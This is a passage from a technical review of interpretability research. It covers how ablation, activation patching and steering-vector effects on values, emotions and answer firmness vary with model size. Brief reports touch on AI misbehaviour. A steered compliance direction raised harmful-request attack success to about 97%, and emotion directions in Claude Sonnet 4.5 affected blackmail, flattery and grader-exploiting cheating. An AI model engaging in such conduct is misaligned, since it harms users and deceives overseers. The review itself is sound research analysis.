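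The large models still have backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected backups in the 12B model from responding, the score fell by another 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all the remaining attention heads was only 0.07. Some heads' responses may cancel out others'. The positive response was also spread across more heads in the larger model. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of it in the 12B model, compared with one in the 1B model.

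Lowering the precision of the retrieval heads' weights gave a similar pattern in Pythia and in OPT, a second model family. But these results all come from one task with templated sentences, and size is not the only factor. The 7B Chinchilla-type model restored about 70% on factual recall, while Pythia 6.9B restored about a third on names. If repair of value representations also declines with size, ablating an honesty direction will reduce honesty more in a large model than in a small one, even when the direction contributes equally in both. Spare copies of the value in the larger model would bias the comparison the other way, and nobody yet knows which effect matters more for values.

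### The same algorithm with different components

Before this work on repair, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* whether Pythia models of different sizes solve a task in the same way. They studied four simple tasks, including the one with Mary and John, in models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. For each model and task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection carries activity from a contrasting prompt.

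The algorithm for the name task has three steps. Some heads detect which name has already appeared twice, others use this to direct attention away from it, and a last set copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues measured each step's effect as a share of all possible influences on the same point in the circuit. The shares were generally above 50% in models from 160M to 2.8B, and above 70% for the last step. The models had small differences, such as the 160M model not using one type of head that the others used to detect repeated names.

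The heads that carry out the steps are much less stable. One head in the 160M model stopped copying names during training, and other heads took over without any visible change in performance. The number of components in a circuit also correlated with model size, at between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. This may be partly because larger models have more components.

The two Pythia studies overlap at sizes from 410M to 2.8B. By Tigges and colleagues' measures, the 1.4B and 2.8B models use the same algorithm for the name task, yet equal damage to the retrieval heads reduces performance by about half a logit in the 2.8B model and not at all in the 1.4B model. Two models can therefore compute an answer in the same way and still respond differently to the same ablation. They fail the working definition's second condition (removal impairs similar behavior) for a reason outside the representation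 being compared.

Tigges and colleagues report that the suppressing heads help the right answer, while Gupta and colleagues report that they hurt it. The studies may disagree because they selected heads differently. When checking the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose removal lowered the score, which excludes any that hurt the right answer. Gupta and colleagues chose heads by their weights.

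Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Deciding whether to tell a user an unwelcome truth is probably more like those tasks than like completing a sentence about Mary and John.

### Swapping word meanings in three unrelated models

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared a much wider range of model sizes, from GPT-2 Small (117M) to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They studied words with two meanings, such as "bank". At each layer, they copied the stream at one token from a sentence using one meaning into a sentence using the other, and checked whether the final prediction matched the copied meaning.

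In all three models, the representations of the two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then drew closer together, while the predictions they led to kept diverging until the final layer. Swapping the late-layer representations still determined the output. Similarity between representations is therefore a poor guide to their influence, even within one model. Zeroing single layers showed that the models depended on different layers, although all three distinguished the two meanings.

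Late layers score high partly because of how the measure is defined. It divides the swapped prediction's distance from the original prediction by its distance from the source prediction, so it grows without limit as the swapped prediction approaches the source. If the researcher reads the prediction at the swapped token, a swap at the last layer replaces everything the output depends on, so any model will reach the maximum there. It is more useful to compare how early the influence starts to build in each model.

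The choice of sentences also matters. One example pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". Models of this kind compute the stream at each token only from that token and the text before it, so the streams at "bank" are identical in the two sentences, and swapping them there changes nothing.

Besides size, these models also differ in training data and architecture, and they come from three companies. Scott and colleagues selected the sentence pairs separately for each model, which gave 66 pairs of unrelated meanings for GPT-2 and 86 for Qwen. The different layer dependencies therefore can't be attributed to scale.

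### Removing one direction from all 80 layers

Jalal-Kamali's experiment on Llama-3.3-70B is a good template for an ablation study of values, although it covers only one model size. It used 100 requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama answered some of them and responded to 42 with a clarifying question instead. Using half of the requests, Jalal-Kamali computed a direction as the difference in mean activations at layer 40 between requests that led to a question and requests that led to an answer. Jalal-Kamali tested the direction on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

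Adding the direction to the stream at layer 40, at doses of about 0.25, 0.5 and 1 times the stream's typical length, raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 50%, 60% and 86%. Subtracting it at the same doses lowered the rate to 16%, 4% and 0%. Removing the direction cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other.

Jalal-Kamali removes the component at every layer, not just layer 40, because later layers can write it back. This blocks self-repair along that direction, but not through other directions.

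Several checks support the result. In the first half, 14 responses changed from a question to an answer and 2 changed the other way, while in the second half all 18 responses that changed went from a question to an answer. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on a particular choice of examples. Removing a random direction barely changed the number of questions (19 and 23), even though it changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 responses in each half.

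The random control is weaker than it looks because ablation removes only the stream's component along a direction, and that component can differ in size even though both directions have length 1. In a stream of 8,192 numbers, the component along a random direction is typically about 1% of the stream's length, while the component along the chosen direction may be far larger. A stricter control would remove an unrelated direction with a component about as large as the chosen one's.

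After the ablation, the model still asked 7 of the original 21 clarifying questions in the first half and 5 of the 23 in the second. The model may have another route to the same behavior, or 50 examples may be too few to find the direction exactly, leaving part of it in the residual stream. Some requests may also be so ambiguous that the model would ask about them regardless. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction accounts for most but not all of the behavior. A comparison of model sizes could usefully report the share of questions that remain alongside the average effect, because that share could show whether a larger model has more routes to the same response.

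The study uses a smaller model only as a control for the probe. A probe on the 70B model's activity predicted which requests would lead that model to ask a question, with 87% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. A probe on a 1B Llama model's activity reached 72%, although the 1B model wrote none of the responses. Both models' activity reflects whether a request is ambiguous, so some of the information that predicts the 70B model's behavior is already in the prompt.

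### When a patch wakes a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching the stream along only one direction can create the illusion that the model uses that direction, even though this method seems more precise than replacing the whole stream. The direction may combine a part that carries the information but doesn't affect the output with a part that could affect the output but is normally inactive.

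Suppose the stream has two numbers. The first shows whether a statement is true, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is zero for true and false statements alike. The false statement gives (−2, 0) and the true one gives (2, 0). Now patch along the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2. The true statement contains √2 of v and the false one contains −√2, so the patch adds 2√2 of v, which is (2, 2), and the result is

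(−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2).

The second number is now 2, a value it doesn't have for either statement, and the output changes. The experimenter could easily conclude that the model stores truth along v and uses it, when the patch has moved information from a part that doesn't affect the output into a pathway that was inactive.

A simple check is to copy the whole stream instead. This gives (2, 0), so the second number stays at zero and the output doesn't change. An effect that appears with the partial patch but not with the full one is suspicious. Difference in means avoids the problem in this example, since (2, 0) − (−2, 0) = (4, 0) has no dormant part. The risk is greater when a researcher searches for the direction with the strongest patching effect, because the search favors directions with a dormant part. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute that patching works through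 dormant pathways.

### Steering without recreating the natural state

Shih and colleagues, whose steering vectors had to be dozens of times longer than the natural change, also tried inserting the natural state directly. They copied the stream at the last token from a prompt with correct examples of a task, such as translating English to Spanish, into a prompt with scrambled examples. Repeating the copy at every remaining layer produced the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models. Copying only at the layer where they normally steer had less than 2% of that effect. Adding the long steering vector once at that layer had 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

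The vector therefore works at a place where the model's own task state has almost no effect by itself. The vector also doesn't seem to set up a lasting state. When Shih and colleagues added it and then subtracted it a few layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared. The effect survived only if they subtracted the vector late in the network, where vectors for other purposes also began to affect the answer.

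The same researchers also found an edit that does change a state. They trained 7B models to track a position as it changes with each move, then altered one hidden part of the stored position without changing the visible text. In a Qwen model, the next step followed from the altered position in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the model was computing with the new value and not just being pushed toward a particular answer.

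For ordinary steering, a test with remapped labels helps to tell whether a vector pushes a model toward the correct answer or toward a particular word. Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The steering effect did not reverse with the labels, and part of it stayed with the same word. The vector had therefore been pushing the models, at least in part, toward a particular word rather than the correct answer.

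Researchers could run the same test on the truth direction in Llama 2. Marks and Tegmark scored it by its effect on the words "TRUE" and "FALSE", so a direction that simply favored the word "TRUE" would also have scored well. If the prompt told the model to label true statements "FALSE" and false ones "TRUE", adding a real truth direction should make "FALSE" more likely.

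## Directions for human values and for holding firm under pressure

Most of the directions tested across model sizes represent truth, everyday concepts or traits such as refusal, but some groups have looked for values in the ordinary sense. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, built directions for the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a standard framework in psychology. The ten are achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature. The theory arranges them in a circle, where neighbors such as benevolence and universalism tend to go together and values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and achievement, tend to conflict.

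### Values expressed with and without instructions

A model may favor tradition in an answer because of its training or because of its instructions. To compare the two cases, Han and colleagues took 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer them both without special instructions and with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to prioritize one of the ten values. Each system prompt used one of 500 wordings.

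GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. Among answers about raising one's salary, one that recommended seeking promotions counted as expressing achievement, while one that urged the user to stop tying self-worth to productivity did not. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 91.5% of a 300-item sample.

The vector is a difference in means, as in the earlier recipes, but it averages the residual stream over every token of an answer:

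v = average of h over answers that express the value − average of h over answers that don't.

Each value gets two vectors, one from the unprompted answers and one from the prompted ones. Unlike contrastive activation addition, this method compares answers to different questions, so the vectors may still contain some information about topic. If questions about jobs produce most of the answers that express achievement, the unprompted achievement vector will partly represent talk about work.

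To test the vectors, Han and colleagues added them at one layer, at every token, and gave the model Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much they resemble the people described, from 1 to 6. In Qwen2.5-7B, the unprompted vectors raised the score for their own value by 1.86 points on average, and the prompted vectors raised it by 2.44. In open-ended answers, scored from 0 to 10, the gains were 1.03 and 1.12. The vectors were multiplied by 4, the largest multiplier that kept the model's loss on the MMLU exam below 5 points.

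A questionnaire only shows how the model describes itself. MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that scores how much a player seeks power and breaks ethical rules, gives better evidence that the vectors affect behavior. Compared with the unsteered model, steering with the prompted power vector raised power-seeking by 11.3% and violations by 12.3%, while steering with the prompted benevolence vector lowered power-seeking by 3.1% and violations by 7.5%. The unprompted vectors moved both scores in the same directions.

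### What the two kinds of vector share

The two vectors for a value overlap, and subtracting the overlap shows what each contributes alone. Suppose the unprompted vector is (5, 0) and the prompted one is (4, 3). The part of the prompted vector that lies along the unprompted one is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves a remainder of (0, 3). In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainders of the prompted vectors still raised the English questionnaire score by 1.31 points, while those of the unprompted vectors raised it by 0.23.

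The subtraction shortens both vectors in the same proportion, because the proportion depends only on the angle between them. So the gap doesn't come from one vector losing a larger share of its length, although the prompted vectors may have been longer to begin with. Length does affect other results. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the multiplier from 2 to 4 reduced the effect of the full prompted vectors from 1.73 to 1.02 but increased that of the shortened ones from 1.10 to 1.75. A multiplier of 4 was probably too large for the full vectors.

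The shared part seems to encode the meaning of the values. For each value, Han and colleagues found the axis that the two vectors have most in common, then plotted the ten axes in two dimensions. The plot roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, while the axes along which the two vectors differ did not. They also amplified individual MLP units whose outputs point along the shared axis. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised questionnaire scores more than amplifying units specific to either kind of vector.

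The prompted vectors add a component that is less specific to any one value. Subtracting the unprompted vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values gives difference vectors that resemble each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Han and colleagues suspected that their common direction represents compliance with instructions, and tested it on harmful requests accompanied by a system prompt that encouraged the model to comply. Adding the direction raised the success rate of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 13.3% to 97.2% on one benchmark and from 23.8% to 90.4% on another. It also made models better at following an instruction about grammatical gender in translation, but hardly helped with strict formatting rules that the models seemed unable to follow.

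Compliance may enter the vector because of how the vector is built. When the system prompt tells a model to value stimulation, an answer that doesn't express stimulation also ignores the instruction, so the prompted contrast mixes the value with obedience. In a study that used prompted vectors at several model sizes, a difference in how the models follow instructions could look like a change in the effect of "benevolence".

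The unprompted vectors produced more varied wording. When the achievement vectors are projected onto the output vocabulary, the prompted one favors words like "success", while the unprompted one affects a wider range of words. Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the unprompted mechanism expresses values through broader associations. Leftover topics in the vector could also contribute to this pattern, since a vector that partly represents the topic of work would raise the scores of many words not closely related to achievement.

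### A good classifier that steers less well

*BACH-V* (2026) argues that a probe's direction for a value can be used both to detect the value and to steer the model. Han and colleagues' results only partly support this. They trained logistic regression probes on the same activity, and the probes distinguished the two kinds of answer with an F1 score of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The table shows how much the questionnaire score rose when they steered with each kind of direction at a multiplier of 5.

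| Model and vector | Difference in means | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unprompted | +2.41 | +1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | +2.84 | +1.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprompted | +1.45 | +0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | +1.88 | +1.24 |

The probe directions do steer, but with only 61% to 71% of the effect. If the probe's vector was shorter, some of the gap comes from its length rather than its direction, as may have been the case for truth in Llama 2. The probe's disadvantage there was large at 13B and much smaller at 70B. Both models in this table have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the table can't show whether the gap also narrows with size for values.

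### Ten values at three sizes of Qwen2.5

Han and colleagues repeated the steering in other models, including the 1.5B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, to check that their conclusions held more widely. Together with the 7B model, these give results for steering the same ten values at three sizes of one family. The table shows the average change in the questionnaire score. The multiplier was 2 for the 1.5B model and 4 for the 7B.

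| Model | Unprompted, English | Prompted, English | Unprompted, five languages | Prompted, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +0.80 | +0.65 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| 7B | +1.86 | +2.44 | +1.74 | +2.21 |
| 32B | +0.91 | +1.17 | +0.66 | +1.07 |

The effect rises from 1.5B to 7B, then falls by about half at 32B. Han and colleagues don't present this as a trend with size, and there are good reasons not to read it as one.

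The maximum score is 6. The unsteered 7B model averages about 2.9, so its largest possible gain is 3.1, and steering with the prompted vectors produced 79% of that. If the 32B model started at 4.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, its gain of 1.17 would be 78% of its possible gain, and the apparent decline would disappear. Han and colleagues found that steering had smaller effects across their models where the unsteered score was already high, with correlations of −0.66 for unprompted vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the effect is the steered score minus the unsteered one, so any error that raises the unsteered score also lowers the effect. Reporting each gain as a share of the possible gain would make the model sizes easier to compare.

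The 7B and 1.5B models also differ in which layers were chosen, although both have 28. In the 7B model, the best layer for almost every value was between 12 and 15, while in the 1.5B model the chosen layers were scattered from 0 to 27. That scatter may come from the selection method, which averages the score over multipliers from 1 to 10. In the 1.5B model, raising the multiplier from 2 to 4 cut the unprompted effect from 0.80 to 0.23 and turned the prompted effect negative. Most of the range was therefore probably too strong for this model, and the search may have picked the layers where too large a multiplier did the least harm. A better search could raise the 1.5B model's result.

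The small model's negative averages over five languages come mainly from Korean, where the score fell by about 1.6 points. The vectors were built from English answers, and the model may handle the Korean questionnaire too poorly for its score to be a useful measure of values. The results therefore show that value vectors can steer models at 1.5B, 7B and 32B in English, but they don't establish how the strength of the effect depends on size.

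### Better organized values in larger models

There is a clearer trend in how value directions relate to one another. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a finer version of Schwartz's theory with 20 values around the circle, each 18° from the next. For two values k steps apart, the theory predicts a similarity of

cos(18° × k),

which is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. They built a difference-in-means vector for each value from 200 pairs of answers, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, and measured the cosine similarity of every pair. The table gives the rank correlation between the measured and predicted similarities.

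| Family | Correlation at each size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B 0.25, 2B 0.34, 4B 0.41, 9B 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B 0.13, 4B 0.30, 12B 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B 0.24, 14B 0.31, 32B 0.33 |

In the base models of all three families, the correlation rises with every step up in size, a more consistent pattern than any found for steering strength. Training Qwen3.5-9B into an assistant roughly halved the correlation, from 0.46 to 0.24. The correlation also depends on the model family, since a 31B Gemma 4 model scored lower than the 4B Qwen3.5.

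It's unclear how precise these numbers are. Abootorabi and colleagues report 0.37 for the 8B Llama model in their comparison of models, but 0.50 for the same model and method in their comparison of methods. That difference is larger than the whole rise from 7B to 32B in Qwen2.5. The reported p-values were also calculated as if the 190 pairs of values were independent, although they all come from the same 20 vectors. Many of the arguments in the data express several values, so related values may have similar vectors partly because they share examples. The correlations fell when the researchers prioritized examples with a single value, but they remained significant.

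A vector can steer without this structure. In Qwen3.5-9B, a method that adjusts a vector until the model prefers the desired answers raised the choice of those answers by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for difference in means, but its vectors' correlation with the theory was only 0.11. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that such methods steer about as well through shortcuts. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B support that conclusion less, because the same method gained 6.0 points and difference in means gained 17.6.

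The structure may matter more for side effects. Methods whose vectors followed the circle more closely also had more orderly effects on other values, so that steering toward one value tended to raise its neighbors and lower its opposites. This evidence is causal but comes from the same two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. If the pattern also held between model sizes, which the study did not test, pushing a larger model toward benevolence would have more predictable effects on its other values.

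### Preferences that become more coherent and easier to read

A model's values also show in its choices between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a set of 500 that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to distinguish a preference between the outcomes from a tendency to pick option A.

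One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random, its three choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. Cycles were much rarer in more capable models, and their rate fell below 1% in the largest.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. Their formula allows for some inconsistency:

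P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the predicted probability that the model chooses x is 84%. These utilities predicted choices better as models grew.

The group also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and the probes became more accurate with scale. More consistent choices would produce some of that improvement, because no probe can predict a choice the model makes at random. But the probes' accuracy also approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices, so consistency probably doesn't explain all of it. The larger models' activity seems to contain utility in a form that is easier to read.

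Even if a probe can read a utility from a model, the model may not use it. More capable models more often picked their highest-utility option in open-ended questions, and the largest did so more than 60% of the time, which connects the utilities with behavior outside the original format. But this is a correlation between two kinds of output, and none of these results involves adding or removing the direction the probe found. Mazeika and colleagues also worked on changing a model's preferences as a whole to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, but that doesn't show what the probe's direction does.

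They often measure scale by MMLU score instead of the number of parameters, and the models come from several companies. The trend may therefore reflect better training data or more training as assistants, as well as size.

### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic provide causal evidence from a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the residual stream over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. Then they removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion.

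These directions affect what the model says it prefers, though emotions aren't values. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74).

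The group then added an emotion vector, scaled to 0.5 times the stream's typical length, at several middle layers and only at the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. The gap between being trusted and committing fraud is 1,882, so steering shifted preferences considerably without reversing the order of the extremes.

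The effects on the model's choices come largely from the chosen directions, although a dose of 0.5 is large enough that a general disturbance might also change them. The experiment used 35 emotion vectors at the same dose, and their effects varied in line with how strongly each emotion had correlated with preference before any steering (r = 0.85). A general disturbance would not produce that pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the emotion representations affect how often the model blackmails, flatters users or cheats on its tasks by exploiting how they are graded.

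These experiments show that directions related to values can have causal effects in a leading commercial model. They used only one model, so they don't show whether the same emotion would have more or less influence in a smaller one.

### Caving and correcting in two Qwen3 models

Holding firm under pressure is a more practical value. A model should keep a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, but reconsider a wrong one. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measures both behaviors. The model answers a multiple-choice question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model answers again. The cave rate is the share of right answers that become wrong, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right.

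The length of the reply makes a big difference. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens before its final answer, it caved on 8.4% of right answers and corrected 12.3% of wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it caved on 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The 8B model ended up with nearly the same rates, 12.6% and 43.1%. If a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the correction rate and k the cave rate, then

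change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak.

For the 4B model with long replies, the user's objection produced a net gain of 5.7 points (0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6).

To look for a direction behind this behavior, Lee recorded the residual stream just after the user's challenge. Lee averaged it over cases where the model kept a right answer, then subtracted the average over cases where the model abandoned one. Adding the difference should make the model hold firm. As a control, Lee used random directions of the same length.

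In Qwen3-4B, adding the vector at layer 18 with a multiplier of 8 cut the cave rate from 6.1% to zero and the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. At the 66% accuracy of the main runs, the challenge would have improved accuracy by about 0.7 points without steering and 0.5 with it, so steering barely changed the challenge's net effect on accuracy. Steering would have looked like a complete success on a benchmark that counted only abandoned right answers. Random directions had no systematic effect, so the result is specific to the chosen direction, but that direction seems to represent keeping any answer, right or wrong.

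Lee tried to separate the two effects by removing the part of the vector that it shared with the corresponding direction for wrong answers, but caving and correction both still fell. Another attempt applied the vector only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right, which raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which first answers were right, the gain would have been 6.9 points.

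In Qwen3-8B, the same recipe produced a much weaker direction, which at best lowered the cave rate from 4.8% to 3.2%. Random directions of the same length also moved caving and correction together, so this small effect may not be specific to the direction. Perfect knowledge of the right answers would have gained only 1.5 points.

The steering tests on both models used replies that began with "The answer is (", which left no room for reasoning. That limits the tests, because caving on right answers and correcting wrong ones seem to be more closely linked when replies are short. Lee trained a probe to distinguish wrong answers the model kept from those it corrected, then used the probe to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The probe did better than chance in both Qwen3 models when replies were cut short, but when replies were long, it added no predictive power beyond the model's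 own confidence. A direction that separates holding firm from stubbornness might therefore exist when the models have room to reason, and these steering tests would have missed it.

Lee also withdrew an earlier result, a cosine similarity of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning right answers and for correcting wrong ones. When Lee shuffled the labels so that the groups were meaningless, the similarity was still between 0.6 and 0.9. Unlike random directions, differences between groups of real activations are often similar, so a high cosine similarity between value vectors may not show that they share a mechanism. The overlap that Han and colleagues found between unprompted and prompted vectors needs the same caution, and their steering results are better evidence of a shared mechanism.

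Results from two Qwen3 models are not enough to conclude that larger models are harder to make firm. The vector may have had a weak effect in the 8B model because a different mechanism determines whether that model keeps its answer. But the recipe may also have found a poor direction, or the 8B model may have needed a different layer or dose.

Even a perfect comparison of these two models would not establish the effect of size, because it would not show how much models differ for other reasons. In the audit of Qwen3 models by Wu and colleagues, steering toward concepts such as Paris was nearly twice as strong in the 8B model as in the 4B, whereas Lee found that steering toward holding firm was weaker in the 8B. Lee measured caving in the 1.7B model but steered only the 4B and 8B. Repeating the steering in the 1.7B model and in Qwen3 models larger than 8B would begin to show whether the weak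 result at 8B is part of a pattern.

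## When a matched direction does not have a matched effect

Lee's recipe may have found a poor direction in Qwen3-8B. One way to avoid this problem is to build a direction once, in a small model, and translate it into the coordinates of a larger one. Translated directions often steer the larger model, but even a perfect translation doesn't guarantee an equal effect.

### Translating a vector between models

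In Google's Gemma 2 family, a token's vector has 2,304 numbers in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B. To connect the two, researchers run the same text through both models, record both streams at each token, and look for the matrix A and the offset p that best satisfy

h_large ≈ A·h_small + p.

This is called an affine map. Researchers fit it on ordinary text without labels for honesty or any other trait.

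A steering vector is a difference between two states, and the offset cancels in any difference. If a push δ moves the small model from h to h + δ, the matching state of the larger model moves by

(A(h + δ) + p) − (Ah + p) = Aδ.

Mapping a steering vector to the larger model therefore requires only the matrix A. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as Av + p, which also adds the offset p. Adding p could make different vectors look alike. Suppose Av is (2, 0, 2) for honesty and (0, 2, 1) for refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.32, and p is (10, 0, 0). Adding p gives (12, 0, 2) and (10, 2, 1), with a similarity of 0.98, so both vectors would push the larger model in almost the same direction. One of the paper's mapped vectors did make the 9B model write about dogs, so the formula may just be a misprint, or p may have been small.

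### From Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B

Bello and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a direction keeps its effect in a larger model. They used ten million tokens of general text to fit a map from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Then they built steering vectors for 13 traits in the 2B model, mapped them into the 9B model, and compared them with vectors built directly there. The traits come from the collection that Tan and colleagues used, and several are close to values, such as support for deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and willingness to use force for good ends.

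For each question, Bello and colleagues measured the difference between the 9B model's logits for the trait answer and its opposite, once when steering with the vector carried over from the small model and once with the 9B model's native vector. The two sets of scores were highly correlated. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for preferring immediate reward to 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching, with 0.92 for deontology and 0.81 for corrigibility. They conclude that a vector from the small model steers the larger one about as well as a native vector.

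The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare the scores after steering rather than the changes that steering causes. Suppose three questions have unsteered scores of −4, 0 and 4, and the native vector raises each by 1, to −3, 1 and 5. A carried vector that did nothing would leave them at −4, 0 and 4, yet the correlation between the two sets would still be 1. Bello and colleagues also report the average squared gap between the scores, which would reveal such a failure. It ranges from 0.005 to 0.096, so the typical gap is between 0.07 and 0.31 logits. Whether that is small depends on how far the native vector moved the scores, which their results table does not show. Comparing these gaps with those from a random vector of the same length would settle whether they are small.

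The layers are also at different relative depths, although Bello and colleagues aimed for similar ones. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but only halfway through the 9B.

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) addressed the same problem as Bello and colleagues at about the same time. According to Bello and colleagues, that study got mixed or negative results with affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear map, trained on the same data as its steering vectors.

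Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the same pair of Gemma models and transferred vectors using only the matrix. They matched layers by how similar the two models' activity was, pairing layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 33 of the 9B. The vectors make a model answer in another language, and the researchers tested them on 163 English prompts that don't ask for another language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for some of the 20 languages.

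| Language | 2B, native vector | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 42% | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Dutch | 67% | 9% | 53% |

The German vector transfers almost perfectly. Both models produce Greek when each uses its own vector, but the transferred vector almost never produces it. An average over languages would hide this difference, because most languages transfer either well or hardly at all.

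French and Dutch show the opposite problem. The native vectors barely work in the 9B model, while the carried ones work on more than half of the prompts. The 9B model therefore has a direction that makes it write French, but the standard recipe, or the dose that came with it, failed to produce the effect. This makes a native vector an unreliable standard for judging a carried one. A researcher who built a new vector at each size would have wrongly concluded that the larger model is hard to steer toward French.

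Vectors for following formatting instructions carried over less well. They sometimes matched native vectors but never beat them, and transfer from the small model to the large one was generally weak. Chen and colleagues suspect that the map failed on the special tokens that mark chat turns, which its training text didn't contain.

### What a map can leave out

Chen and colleagues found that carried vectors worked better for languages that are common in the kind of web text they used to fit the map. Fitting minimizes the map's total error, and Greek is rare in that text, so errors on Greek add little to the total. Values could have the same problem, because a value may account for very little of the variation in the stream.

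The effect is easy to calculate for ridge regression, a common way to fit these maps that penalizes large entries in A. In the simplest case, where the true relationship is one to one and the coordinates vary independently, a coordinate with variance s² gets the coefficient

a = s² / (s² + λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the first coordinate represents the topic and has a variance of 100, the second represents honesty and has a variance of 1, and λ is 10. The coefficients are then 0.91 for the topic and 0.09 for honesty. A steering vector of (1, 1), half topic and half honesty, becomes (0.91, 0.09), which is almost entirely topic. Rescaling it to its old length doesn't restore the honesty. The map still looks excellent by the usual measure, because it accounts for about 98% of the variation in the larger model's stream.

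A feature can strongly affect a network's output while accounting for little of the variation in the network's activity. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) distinguishes a feature's computational role, meaning its contribution to the output once the network has computed it, from its share of that variation. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to report two independent properties of its input, one easy to compute and the other hard. The easy property accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in the network's activity, even though the network had to report both. If recognizing dishonesty is harder than recognizing that a text is about cooking, an honesty direction could likewise account for less of the variation than a cooking direction.

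The maps that Sadeghi and Becker fitted between three models from different families have a related weakness. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation on new Wikipedia sentences, the kind of text they were fitted on, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment that the researchers wanted to study.

The difference in width also limits the map between the models. A matrix that takes in 2,304 numbers can only produce vectors within a 2,304-dimensional part of the larger model's 3,584-dimensional stream. If the larger model represents a distinction outside that part, no vector mapped from the small model can reach it. A mapped vector may therefore fail because of the map, so its failure alone isn't good evidence that the larger model lacks the value or uses it differently.

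### Shorter reasoning from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

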